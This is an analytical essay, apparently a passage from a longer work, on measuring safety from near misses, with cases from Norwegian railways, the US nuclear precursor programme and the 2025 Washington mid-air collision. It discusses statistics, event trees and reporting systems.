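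The fitted trend uses the data better than a recent count would, but it can't test Amalberti's claim that safety eventually stops improving, because the fitted curve falls by the same percentage every year indefinitely. If the decline had stopped in 2001, the fitted rate would imply about 2.5 fatal train accidents over the next ten years, compared with about two if it had continued. The one accident that occurred is consistent with either possibility.

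### Three readings of a rising count

Norwegian railways introduced incident reporting in the mid-1990s, partly because accidents had become so rare. Staff report trains that pass red signals, but also burnt-out bulbs, cracked windows and trains that stop before every carriage has reached the platform. Reports rose from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011. There were 35 accidents of all kinds in each of those years, most of them not fatal. In 2011 there were about 500 reported incidents for each accident.

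Elvik and Voll suggest three explanations for this increase. The railways could have become more dangerous. If every incident is a hazard that somebody failed to control, more incidents should lead to more accidents, perhaps after a delay. Staff could also have become more vigilant, spotting hazards earlier and dealing with them, in which case accidents should fall as reports rise. Or only the reporting could have changed. Staff may have distrusted the new system in 2002, then found that managers did not punish them for using it, and started to report things they had always dealt with quietly.

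Accidents fell from 78 in 2003 to 12 in 2007 while incident reports rose, which suggests greater vigilance. Reports kept rising as accidents climbed back to 35 by 2011, a pattern more consistent with growing danger. But accidents were unusually rare from 2006 to 2009, so the later increase may have been a return to normal. Elvik and Voll did not interview staff about the reporting system, and detailed figures for most types of incident were not public.

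They also divided the number of accidents by the number of reports. The result fell steeply until 2007, and they took this as a sign that staff were controlling hazards better. That inference is weak, because the ratio would fall in the same way if staff reported more and nothing else changed. The basic problem is that two counts depend on three unknowns:

reported incidents = true incidents × share that staff report

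accidents = true incidents × share that become accidents

If there were 15,995 incidents in both 2002 and 2011, and staff reported 17% of them in 2002 and all of them in 2011, the railway was equally safe in both years. If staff instead reported every incident in both years, incidents rose almost sixfold, and the safeguards must have become almost six times better at stopping incidents from becoming accidents, because there were still 35 accidents. Both accounts fit the figures exactly, and more years of the same two counts would not show which is correct. An analyst would need a count that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as events that signalling equipment logs automatically.

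Reports can also fall without any change in safety. At Alnabru, a freight yard in Oslo, the train company CargoNet recorded 923 near misses in 2003 and 48 in 2009. According to the Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on railway accident with freight car set that rolled uncontrolledly* (2011), the company attributed the drop mainly to staff no longer reporting problems they found and fixed before departure.

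More recent figures are just as hard to interpret. *Årsrapport 2025*, the annual report of Norway's rail regulator, Statens jernbanetilsyn, gives 33,940 reported incidents for 2024 and 37,247 for 2025. These totals include trams and the metro, so they are not directly comparable with the 15,995 for 2011. Between 2024 and 2025, accidents and serious incidents involving trains fell from 890 to 846. Chance alone could easily produce a fall of that size, though the regulator suggested that its safety requirements were having an effect.

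The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority keeps its own count of the railway accidents and incidents that people notify it about. That count fell by 29%, from 384 in 2024 to 274 in 2025. The authority's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) attributes the fall partly to a change in how people notify it of near misses. Over the same period, one of the other official counts rose by 10% and another fell by 5%.

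### Why most passed signals are harmless

From 2006 to 2011, Norwegian trains passed a stop signal nearly 700 times a year. These signals are mainly meant to prevent collisions, but in 574 cases a year the signal was faulty and the track ahead was clear. In another 28, a traffic controller had turned the signal red too late for the driver to stop, often while rearranging traffic around a delayed train. In the remaining 90 or so, a driver passed a signal that correctly showed an occupied track, and some of these trains were moving slowly around a yard with no passengers on board.

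About 87% of the incidents therefore had little or no potential to become a collision, so the total could easily mislead a manager. If the 90 serious cases doubled while engineers repaired enough signals to prevent 200 false alarms, the total would fall by 110 even though the danger had grown.

Even the serious cases are usually several steps from a collision. For passenger trains on electric lines, Elvik and Voll listed six safeguards:

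1. When a train enters a section of track, the signal behind it turns red automatically.
2. Before the train leaves a station, the conductor checks the signal as well as the driver.
3. Traffic controllers watch every train on a panel and may notice one that has passed a red signal.
4. Automatic train control brakes a train that is approaching a red signal too fast.
5. Controllers can phone the driver.
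6. Controllers can cut the power to the line.

In the 11 years after 2000, no train collided with another after passing a red signal. The collision at Åsta in 2000 may have happened because a train passed a red signal, but the investigators could not rule out a signalling fault. By the rule of three, 11 years without such a collision are still compatible with a true rate as high as about one every four years.

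### Drivers who trust the brakes

Automatic train control relies on pairs of signals. The approach signal stands 800 to 1,000 metres before the main one and shows the driver what the main signal will show. If the main signal is red, equipment in the track communicates with the train and calculates its speed, and the system applies the brakes if the driver does not slow down enough.

Some drivers have come to use automatic train control (ATC) as a normal way of stopping. In an interview that Elvik and Voll quote from an earlier Norwegian study, a driver said that "you use ATC now and then for automatic stopping". Elvik and Voll call this behavioural adaptation, meaning that people take less care once they trust a safeguard to catch their mistakes. Managers can also come to rely on safeguards in this way. Years ago, the railway dropped the second check of the signal for freight trains, which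 carry only a driver. This saved money, and the later safeguards would probably catch a mistake.

Drivers' experience encourages such trust. On a long route a driver may pass more than 100 signals, almost all of them green. An unexpected red usually turns out to be a fault, and a driver who passes one by mistake normally stops soon afterwards without harm. Nobody passes red signals on purpose, according to Elvik and Voll, but drivers who expect green may react too late.

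This evidence shows that some drivers rely on automatic braking, but not how many do or how much later they brake. It also doesn't show that the railway is less safe as a result. If automatic braking almost always works, drivers could become much less careful and still have fewer collisions than they had without it. But their care and the automatic brakes are then no longer independent safeguards, so multiplying the two failure rates would underestimate the chance of a collision.

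Elvik and Voll thought automatic braking could probably fail only if a train's brakes were defective, and they considered it highly unlikely that a failure would get past it. On 22 March 2024 a freight train left Bergen with brakes working only on its locomotive. Staff had closed the valves in the brake pipe to the wagons while the driver dealt with a faulty display. During this work a dispatcher called to ask whether the train could leave early, and nobody remembered to reopen the valves. The driver did the compulsory brake test on the way, but on an uphill stretch, where the train slowed normally.

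The freight train passed a stop signal at Arna station at about 75 km/h. The points there sent it away from the main track and into a buffer stop, and it came to rest in the mouth of a tunnel. Inside the tunnel was a passenger train with about 170 people on board. The freight driver had minor injuries and nobody died. According to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority, the points limited how far the freight train travelled into the tunnel. The points were not among the six safeguards that Elvik and Voll had listed.

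### The forgotten rule at Alnabru

Elvik and Voll also discuss a fatal accident at Alnabru on 24 March 2010. A line of empty container wagons had been standing since about 4.20 in the morning, held only by a brake built into the track. Just before 1 p.m. a crew added another wagon and uncoupled their engine. The traffic controller then set a route out and released the brake, believing the engine was still attached and about to pull the wagons away for loading. The wagons ran downhill to the harbour, reached about 125 km/h and crashed into a terminal building. They killed three people and injured four.

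Two rules could have prevented this. Staff were supposed to apply the wagons' own brakes if a train stood for more than four hours, and this one had stood for more than eight. The controller was also supposed to check that a locomotive had control of the wagons before setting that route. The controller learned of both rules from the police after the accident.

Elvik and Voll take the case to show how a long period without accidents can make people overconfident and less interested in safety routines. They write that the yard had operated for nearly 40 years without a serious accident, and that staff had never practised the four-hour rule and did not understand the reason for it. Their explanation is plausible, but the yard's record was worse than they describe. The Accident Investigation Board Norway lists a 1981 accident in which wagons broke loose from a track brake at Alnabru, caught up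 with a locomotive and derailed further down the line, causing extensive damage.

The railway had learned from that accident and arranged for the points below the brake to guide runaway wagons onto a track inside the yard. In 2006 snow and ice caused another set of wagons to break loose, but they hit a shunting engine after 50 metres and did little damage. The investigators wrote then that wagons breaking loose there could not get out of the yard. However, the points protected the main line only if nobody had set a different route, and in 2010 the controller had just set one. The arrangement worked for wagons that broke loose by themselves, but it did not cover a controller releasing them by mistake.

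Incident reports gave little warning of the accident. The database held about 1,900 reports from Alnabru, mostly about loads that staff had not secured properly, and only two were relevant. In a risk assessment in 2000, consultants had considered the danger of wagons breaking loose and hitting a train. They rated the consequences as catastrophic but expected this to happen less than once in 100 years, although wagons had already escaped from the yard in 1938 and 1981.

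Enforcing the brake rule would have helped, but parking brakes also create risks. In 1993 a Norwegian driver set off in a diesel locomotive with the parking brake on, noticed smoke after about ten kilometres and got out to release the brake. The locomotive rolled away without the driver and hit a local train, killing several people. Elvik and Voll conclude that routines that depend on memory are unreliable because people can forget to start or finish them.

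Alnabru had another runaway in October 2022, when a locomotive rolled away after about 12 hours on a slope where parking had become normal practice. Air had slowly leaked out of its main brakes, and nobody had tested whether the parking brake alone could hold it. The locomotive stopped without hitting anything, according to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on runaway locomotive on the Alnabru freight terminal* (2023).

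### Do minor events predict major ones?

The hope that reducing small accidents will prevent large ones is much older than Norway's reporting system. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote that for each workplace accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers have often drawn these numbers as a triangle and assumed that reducing the minor accidents at the base would also reduce the major ones at the top.

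The ratio does not justify that assumption. Suppose a chemical plant has 300 slips on its stairs every year and one serious fire every ten years. Better handrails might halve the slips, but the risk of fire would stay the same. Heinrich's numbers are averages over accidents with different causes, and such ratios also change over time. Norwegian railways had 78 reported incidents per accident in 2002 and about 460 in 2011. Heinrich may not have meant the ratio as a prediction. *Why minor accidents DON'T predict major ones*, an article in the trade publication SHP, attributed that idea to him, but a reader objected that he had never suggested it.

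Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, argue that fewer recorded incidents can even go with more deaths. They cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991 that found a correlation of −0.82 between incident rates and deaths. A correlation of −1 means that one figure always falls at a constant rate as the other rises, and 0 means no such relationship. Under-reporting could explain the result, because a company can hide a bruised hand much more easily than a death, and the places with few recorded incidents may have been the ones where workers didn't report them.

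Dekker and Pitzer add that passengers face a higher risk of death on airlines that report fewer incidents, but the evidence for this is much weaker than they suggest. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared major US airlines between January 1990 and March 1996. They measured each airline's risk as the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed. To calculate this, they added up the proportion of passengers killed in each crash and divided the total by the number of flights.

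The correlation between this risk and the rate of non-fatal incidents was −0.10. It was −0.29 for non-fatal accidents and −0.34 for serious non-fatal accidents. Airlines with more of these events therefore tended to have a slightly lower risk, and counting only the worse events made the count a poorer guide. But even with 20 airlines, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.44 in either direction before chance was an unlikely explanation.

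Barnett and Wang's other results weaken the comparison further. The largest US airlines had only 15 fatal accidents between 1987 and 1996, and chance could explain the differences between them. USAir's risk was about five times that of the others in that decade, but about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. If the airlines were about equally safe, the differences in their death rates were mostly due to luck, which no incident count could have predicted. The study therefore does not show that incidents are unrelated to crashes, though it gives no reason to rank airlines by incident counts.

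Barnett and Wang still thought safety staff should learn whatever they could from every minor event, and objected only to using the totals as a measure of safety. Studying an incident can reveal a weak safeguard even if the yearly total means nothing. Totals can also help managers decide where to look. Bane NOR, which manages Norway's tracks, lists the level crossings with the most incidents, and one of them, Nordby, has had 90.

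A count may also work better if it leaves out harmless events. Belgian trains passed 51 red signals in 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *Over 50 trains ran a red light on Belgian railways last year* (2025), but only 14 reached the point where another track met theirs. Those 14 trains came much closer to a collision than one that stops a few metres past the signal. But analysts can overlook the precursors that matter. A draft risk analysis for Alnabru in 2004 considered several ways wagons could break loose, but not the route they took six years later.

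Precursors that are closer to an accident are rarer. Chance typically moves a yearly count of 14 up or down by about four, so a railway that cut the true rate by 20% might need more than a decade to see the difference. Nuclear regulators try to learn more from each event by calculating how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail.

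## Nuclear reactors: calculating how close an event came to an accident

In Norway's incident statistics, a faulty signal on an empty line counts the same as a train running towards another train. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried to avoid this problem by weighing events by how close they came to an accident. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates the chance that a real event at a nuclear plant would have ended in core damage, meaning that the nuclear fuel overheats and starts to break up or melt. Fuel keeps producing heat long after a reactor shuts down, so most paths to core damage involve losing either the cooling water or the power to pump it.

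In 1978 a committee that reviewed the NRC's main study of reactor risk recommended analysing real precursors with the methods the study had applied to imagined accidents. Work on the programme began in June 1979, less than three months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

### From a report to a score

Plants must report certain failures and shutdowns to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a contractor, Idaho National Laboratory, reviews 100 to 200 of these reports a year and screens out about 85%. It keeps reports of events that meet set criteria, such as involving a loss of grid power or the failure of a safety system.

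An NRC analyst then places each remaining event in an event tree. The tree starts with a disturbance and splits at each safeguard, with one branch for success and one for failure. Every path ends with either a safe reactor or core damage, and the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its branches.

Suppose a valve sticks open and cooling water escapes. The operators should notice and close a second valve behind it, and an emergency pump should start automatically to replace the lost water. Either response is enough to protect the fuel. Operators miss the problem 5% of the time, and the pump fails 2% of the time.

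| Operators | Pump | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the second valve | Works | Safe | 0.931 |
| Close the second valve | Fails | Safe | 0.019 |
| Miss the problem | Works | Safe | 0.049 |
| Miss the problem | Fails | Core damage | 0.001 |

The event's score is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. The NRC calls this score the conditional core damage probability because it is the chance of core damage given that the event happened.

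The analyst assigns a failure probability of 1 to anything that failed during the event. If the pump was disassembled for maintenance when the valve stuck, the score rises to 0.05. Safeguards that worked keep their usual failure rates, because the analyst wants to estimate how often the same situation would lead to an accident. The score is therefore no lower if the operators closed the valve promptly.

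When a safeguard is broken for a while but nothing else goes wrong, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Suppose that for three months, one of a plant's two emergency generators could not have started. The plant loses grid power about once in 25 years, so the chance of losing it in those three months was 1%. The other generator fails 2% of the time, and in a tenth of those cases the crew cannot restore power before the fuel overheats. The chance of core damage was therefore 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 50,000. It would have been 50 times lower with both generators available, so the fault accounted for nearly all of it.

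A broken safeguard counts as a precursor if it raises the chance of core damage by at least 1 in a million. An event that shuts down the reactor must meet the same threshold and also carry a higher chance of core damage than certain common kinds of shutdown at the same plant. The NRC calls a precursor important at 1 in 10,000 and significant at 1 in 1,000. It reports significant precursors, such as the stuck valve in the example, to Congress.

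In Issues in Science and Technology, Phimister, Bier and Kunreuther, who studied precursors for the National Academy of Engineering, described the compromise involved in choosing a threshold. If the threshold is too high, dangerous events go unreported, and if it is too low, analysts get too many trivial reports to handle. The NRC uses a narrow definition, so it relies on other schemes, including those that plants run themselves, to catch the events this definition leaves out. US veterans' hospitals instead accept reports of anything related to safety, including ideas for improvements.

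### Adding up the scores

Engineers can also use the scores to estimate the accident rate. Suppose reactors have ten stuck valves in 100 reactor-years, each with a score of 1 in 1,000. The scores add up to 0.01 accidents, which suggests a core damage rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Without scores, showing that the rate is that low would take 30,000 accident-free reactor-years, by the rule of three. Scores require less operating experience because they use the failure rates of parts such as pumps, which fail often enough for engineers to measure those rates.

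The calculation again assumes that the safeguards fail independently. But operators who misread their instruments and think the reactor has too much water might both leave the valve open and switch off the emergency pump. If half the crews who miss the open valve also switch off the pump, the event should score about 0.025 instead of 0.001.

Analysts also have to avoid counting the same risk twice. The NRC gives the example of a plant with one generator broken for three months. The computer model already accounts for the other generator being out for maintenance 1.48% of the time, or about 32 hours in three months. If the plant's records show 15 hours of maintenance, an analyst who enters those hours as an additional fault counts them twice.

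Adding up the scores introduces a less obvious kind of double counting. Suppose the valve in the table sticks 1,000 times, which should lead to one accident on average. In about 931 cases both safeguards work, and each case scores 0.001, for a total of 0.93. In 19 cases the pump fails and the score is 0.05, which adds 0.95. In 49 cases the operators miss the problem and the score is 0.02, which adds 0.98. The one accident adds 1. The total is nearly four accidents, although the true average is one, because analysts raise a score when a safeguard fails but do not lower it when a safeguard works. Scores are therefore better for ranking events than for estimating an overall accident rate.

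### Davis-Besse, September 1977

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was six months old and running at 9% power on 24 September 1977, when a false signal cut off the water to one of its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and closed nine times before sticking open. According to NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, an operator shut down the reactor, and within six minutes the cooling water had reached its boiling point. The operator took about 25 minutes to realise that the relief valve was open and close a second valve behind it.

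During that time a misleading gauge made the problem harder to spot. Operators used the water level in a connected tank, the pressurizer, to judge how much water was in the reactor. As the reactor water boiled, steam pushed more water into the tank, so the gauge rose to its maximum while the reactor was losing water.

Eighteen months later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A high reading on the same kind of gauge misled the operators. By then such valves had stuck open nine times at the company's plants, but the company had not told its customers. One of its senior engineers had warned 13 months before the accident that operators needed more precise instructions, but the warning got lost inside the company. Clearer instructions could have prevented the accident.

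The precursor programme did not exist in 1977, but analysts later scored the September event at 1 in 1,000. They gave 3 in 100 to a test at Davis-Besse that December, in which operators found they could control neither of the emergency pumps that feed water to the steam generators. *Interim Research Information Letter 136 for the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (Minogue, 1983), an internal memo by the NRC's research director, lists the September event 44th among the 52 most significant events from 1969 to 1979.

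In the analysts' event tree, the September event led to core damage only if an operator failed to close the second valve, so the score depended on how likely they thought that mistake was. Engineers can test a pump many times to find its failure rate, but nobody had measured how often this gauge would mislead trained operators. Minogue acknowledged that risk models were poor at representing operators who do something harmful, as opposed to forgetting a step.

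The low score may have been reasonable for a new reactor at 9% power, which had little heat to remove. But the useful lesson was that the gauge could read full while the reactor was losing water, and engineers could have acted on that without knowing any probabilities. Minogue made a similar point about an event in June 1980, when a reactor at Browns Ferry in Alabama failed to shut down on command. The event scored only about 3 in 10,000 because the fault had not existed for long, but he still considered it an important warning about shutdown systems.

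### The 1982 estimate and the industry's reply

*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), the programme's first study, covered about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. Minarick and Kukielka examined 529 of them in detail and identified 169 precursors, of which 52 scored at least 1 in 1,000. About 38% of these 52 involved human error. From the scores, they estimated a rate of 1.7 to 4.5 core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years for American reactors. At that rate, a country with 70 reactors would have one every three to eight years.

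This was far higher than most people in the industry believed. Minogue calculated that the risk studies published for individual plants averaged about 0.3 per 1,000 reactor-years. Novak sent the study to the appeal board in a licensing case, noting in *Board Notification (BN-82-75)* that it was a contractor's assessment and not the NRC's position. He added that changes the NRC had already ordered should remove about 85% of the risk.

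The industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, concluded in September 1982 that the estimate was 30 times too high. According to Minogue, the institute argued that the event trees did not match the plants' actual equipment, that some of the events were irrelevant, and that the study gave operators too little credit for improvising. These were reasonable objections to a method that used generic event trees for very different plants.

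The institute also lowered the estimate in two ways that are harder to defend. It allowed for repairs that plants made after Three Mile Island, which matter for future risk but could not have made reactors safer in the 1970s. It also added operating time from after 1979 without adding the precursors from that period, which would make almost any rate look lower. After considering all the comments, the original team cut its estimate by only about a quarter, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years.

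The study had allowed for an error as large as the industry alleged. William Cottrell, who directed the centre where the authors worked, wrote in the preface that the estimate might be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high. About half of the estimate came from Three Mile Island alone. Cottrell asked whether, under the conditions of early 1979, such an accident would have happened every four years or every hundred, but this could not be determined from the study.

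The later accident record provides a rough check on the 1982 study's estimates. American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another core damage accident. Even at the study's lowest rate, they should have had about seven, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 900. Either the estimate was too high or reactors became much safer, and both may be true. The 1979 accident led to better equipment, procedures and training.

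A second study, also called *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, described 58 precursors from 1980 and 1981 and used a method revised in response to the criticism. Minogue reported a preliminary estimate of 0.25 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years for those two years. At that rate, 4,000 reactor-years would bring one accident on average, with a 37% chance of none. The industry's much lower figure is also consistent with a clean record, so even after four decades of operation without an accident, we could not tell which estimate is closer to the true rate.

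Minogue thought the method was most reliable for picking out the events that deserved attention and least reliable for estimating the overall accident rate. That is probably the fairest conclusion from the dispute. Each further step along an event tree relies less on observation and more on calculation, and core damage is the last step. Even if every score in the 1982 study was ten times too high, the NRC could still have used the list of 52 events to decide what to investigate.

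### The corroded lid at Davis-Besse

In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in cooling water leaking from a cracked nozzle had eaten through the thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC scored the plant's condition at 6 in 1,000. As of 2024 the NRC's list of significant precursors had 57 events, not counting Three Mile Island. This was the most recent, and one of seven at Davis-Besse.

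The score covered both the lid and the pumps that would have been needed if the lid had burst. These pumps would have had to collect the spilled water from the bottom of the building and return it to the reactor. But debris could have clogged the screens in front of them, and the high-pressure pumps might also have failed while recycling the water.

Scoring such faults separately can badly underestimate the danger. Suppose a corroded lid has a 1 in 100 chance of bursting during the year, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a sound one. Good screens clog in 1 of every 1,000 bursts, and bad ones in half of them. An analyst who knows only about the lid calculates a 1 in 100,000 risk of a burst with clogged screens, and one who knows only about the screens calculates 1 in 20,000. With both faults, the risk is 1 in 200, about 80 times the sum of those two figures.

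NRC analysts therefore search for faults that existed at the same time. They can miss some combinations because they normally look back no more than a year and because plants do not usually have to report the failure of one pump in a system that has several.

The lid also shows how much a score can depend on engineers' judgement. They couldn't look up a failure rate, as they would for a pump, because no plant had a record of how often half-corroded reactor lids burst. The acid had also been corroding the steel for years before anyone found the cavity, and during that time the risk was rising with no event to report or score.

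### Recent results

*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) presents the programme's findings for 2024. Plants submitted 165 reports, of which 24 remained for analysis after screening. The NRC identified ten precursors, including one found through an inspection rather than from these reports. Most of the ten involved emergency generators. The highest final score was 4 in a million, for a loss of grid power at the South Texas plant.

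There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years since the programme began. The NRC also reports a clear fall since 1969. This probably understates the improvement, because early analysts often ignored failures that left a backup working, but the simpler calculations that analysts used until 1992 may have exaggerated the danger of some early events.

Hunter found no statistically significant rise in any type of precursor over the past decade and concluded that the industry's safety efforts remained effective. About seven precursors a year is weak evidence for that conclusion, because chance alone typically moves such a count up or down by nearly three. If the true rate had risen by 5% a year throughout the decade, the test would probably have missed it. Hunter also noted that generator failures had caused 16 precursors in three years, which equalled the record.

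The total risk is even harder to track than the number of events. Two losses of grid power account for about 65% of the risk from all 74 precursors. Weighting events by risk keeps trivial ones from dominating the total, but it also makes the total depend on a few severe events, which are rare. The NRC later told Congress that no event at a commercial plant in fiscal 2025 met its criteria for an abnormal occurrence, one of which is a score of 1 in 1,000.

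### What analysts need to know first

Analysts can meaningfully estimate how close an event came to an accident only if they know how the accident would unfold and how often each safeguard fails, and if the design changes slowly enough for old failure rates to still apply. Reactors nearly meet these conditions. The physics of overheating fuel is well understood, and plants repeatedly test the same kinds of pumps and generators. Scoring a near miss in another field, such as AI, would require comparable knowledge of that field.

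Even for reactors, the numbers can be rough. The 1982 study estimated how often one type of emergency water system failed from only eight events. It also weighted each failure by 0.1, 0.5 or 1, based on a judgement of whether a crew could have repaired it in time, so one judgement could change a result tenfold. The study found that many of its failure rates were within a factor of ten of those in the NRC's earlier risk study. That is encouraging for a single safeguard, but if three rates multiplied together are each ten times too low, the score is 1,000 times too low.

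The estimates also stay accurate only if the plant's design stays the same. Minogue warned that both the precursor estimates and the plants' own risk studies were going out of date, because owners were fixing the weaknesses the studies had found. Today the NRC keeps a separate computer model of each plant and can update it when equipment changes.

### Fukushima and the missing branches

An event tree can mislead if its list of disturbances is incomplete. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The emergency generators started as planned, but less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of them, and three reactors melted down.

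Suppose a plant has two generators that each fail once in 50 attempts. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 2,500. But suppose one in 100 earthquakes that cut the grid also sends a wave that floods both generators. The chance of losing both in such an earthquake is slightly more than 1 in 100, about 26 times higher. Engineers could test the generators every month for decades without discovering the flood risk, because the tests would never include a flood. They would have to think of the wave, then estimate its frequency from geology and historical records.

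By the end of 2017, all of the NRC's models included earthquakes, and since 2020 analysts have also considered high winds when they score broken equipment. But most of the models still leave out fires or floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge these using other studies, some of them from the 1990s.

Fires are a surprising gap, because the highest score on the NRC's list, 4 in 10, is for a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975. An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to electrical cables. One of the reactors lost all its emergency cooling systems, and the crew had to cool it with other pumps. The statistics include that fire because it happened, but an analyst scoring a broken pump today also needs to consider hypothetical fires that could disable the backup.

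In *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, Epstein, a risk analyst who has worked on nuclear plants and the Space Shuttle, argues that this is a general weakness of risk models. He thinks they concentrate on familiar disturbances, which well-run plants already handle, so an accident that does happen is likely to start with something else. His evidence comes partly from software, where rarely used code fails more often than code that runs all the time. How well this applies to pumps and valves is uncertain, but Amalberti reached a similar conclusion about the accidents that remain in very safe industries. Epstein still thinks the models are worth building, because people learn more from working out how a plant could fail than from the final number.

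Fukushima also involved several reactors at once, but the NRC scores each reactor separately. When an emergency generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 2023, the final scores were 1 in 100,000 for one reactor and 1 in 200,000 for the other. Neither score measures the chance that both reactors would melt down together.

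## The 2025 Washington mid-air collision: warnings recorded but not acted on

US nuclear regulators score precursors by a common method and keep the results in one list. US aviation collects far more near misses but spreads them over about ten separate systems. By January 2025, those systems held many reports and thousands of radar records of airliners and helicopters passing close to each other near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. On 29 January, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided there, killing 67 people. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, called it the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001. After a near miss in 2013, air traffic controllers had proposed moving the helicopter route away from where the collision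 later happened.

### How US airlines came to rely on precursors

In 1976 NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, set up a confidential reporting system. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA accounts of what went wrong, and its analysts remove the names before publishing the accounts. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone.

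Airlines later added their own reporting schemes, which the NTSB describes in its final report on the collision, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). A committee of managers, union representatives and FAA staff reviews each pilot's report and looks for a remedy. Nobody may discipline a pilot on the basis of a report the committee accepts, but it does not accept reports of gross negligence, crime or drug use. Controllers have a similar scheme. Airlines also analyse recorder data from routine flights.

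In 2007 the government and the industry began pooling their data. A contractor removes the airlines' identities and looks for patterns. The pool grew from 42 members in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. It now has recorder data from over 32 million flights and radar data from over 120 million.

According to The New Atlantis' *If the Reagan Airport crash was "waiting to happen," why didn't anyone stop it?* (2025), the main result people credit to this approach is that no major US airline had a fatal crash in the 15 years before the collision. Luck cannot explain that record. In the 1980s, scheduled US airlines had about one fatal accident per million departures. At that rate, they would have had about 75 fatal accidents in 15 years even with only five million flights a year, which is fewer than they actually make.

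The reporting programmes probably contributed to the improvement, and pooling began shortly before the crash-free run. How much they contributed is harder to say, because fatal accidents also became rarer worldwide and there is no comparable group of airlines that went without the programmes.

### The collision

At 8.43 p.m. a controller in the airport's tower asked American Airlines flight 5342, arriving from Wichita with 64 people on board, to land on runway 33 instead of the main runway. This would leave a gap for waiting planes to take off. To reach runway 33, the jet had to swing out over the east side of the Potomac River and descend across Route 4, a helicopter route along the river's east bank. An Army Black Hawk with a crew of three was heading for the same place. One of its pilots was taking an annual flying test with night-vision goggles.

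Just under two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The jet was more than six nautical miles away and one of five planes approaching in the dark. The controller said it was "circling" to runway 33, but the word "circling" did not come through on the helicopter's radio. The instructor on board replied that they had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes the pilot responsible for watching the other aircraft and keeping clear of it. The controller agreed. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet.

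Twenty seconds before the collision, with an alarm sounding in the tower, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet and then told them to pass behind it. At that moment, a helicopter pilot pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of the instruction. The instructor again reported an aircraft in sight. In the jet, the collision-avoidance system announced "Traffic, traffic", but it is designed not to tell pilots to climb or descend when they are below 900 feet. The jet's crew noticed the helicopter about one second before the two aircraft collided at roughly 278 feet.

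The helicopter should have been no higher than 200 feet. But even at 200 feet over the river bank, it would have passed only about 75 feet below a plane descending normally to runway 33, and the gap shrank towards the middle of the river. Army standards let pilots drift 100 feet from their intended altitude, so the permitted error was larger than the gap.

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first blamed the FAA, which had put the helicopter route too close to a landing path and had not regularly reviewed it or acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. The NTSB also blamed the air traffic system's reliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, and the Army's failure to make sure its pilots understood the errors in their altimeters. In the tower, one controller was handling both helicopters and planes, although enough staff were on duty to divide the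 work.

Several safeguards were therefore meant to keep the two aircraft apart, but most of them depended on someone picking out one aircraft's lights against those of a city at night, so darkness and heavy traffic weakened them simultaneously.

### What the records contained

The NTSB searched the separate systems for close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport:

| Record | Period | Close calls found | Who could use it |
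|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports to airlines | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 of 16,116 reports | Airlines, data pool |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011 – Aug 2023 | 26 of 520 reports | FAA, data pool |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 90 of 172,518 reports | FAA, data pool |
| NASA's confidential reports | 1988 – 2024 | 33 reports | Anyone |
| Cockpit traffic warnings on flight recorders | 2021 – 2024 | 5,328 warnings | Airlines, data pool |
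| Radar tracks | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 15,214 encounters | FAA, data pool |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019 – Feb 2025 | None | Army |

The radar figure is the number of times an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Many of these encounters may have been harmless, because pilots who can see each other are allowed to pass that close. But in 85 of them, all involving arriving airliners, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. That is about two a month, or one for every 11,000 of the airport's 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings in the same period. (The NTSB's table gives this share as 0.004%, but 85 out of 944,179 is 0.009%.)

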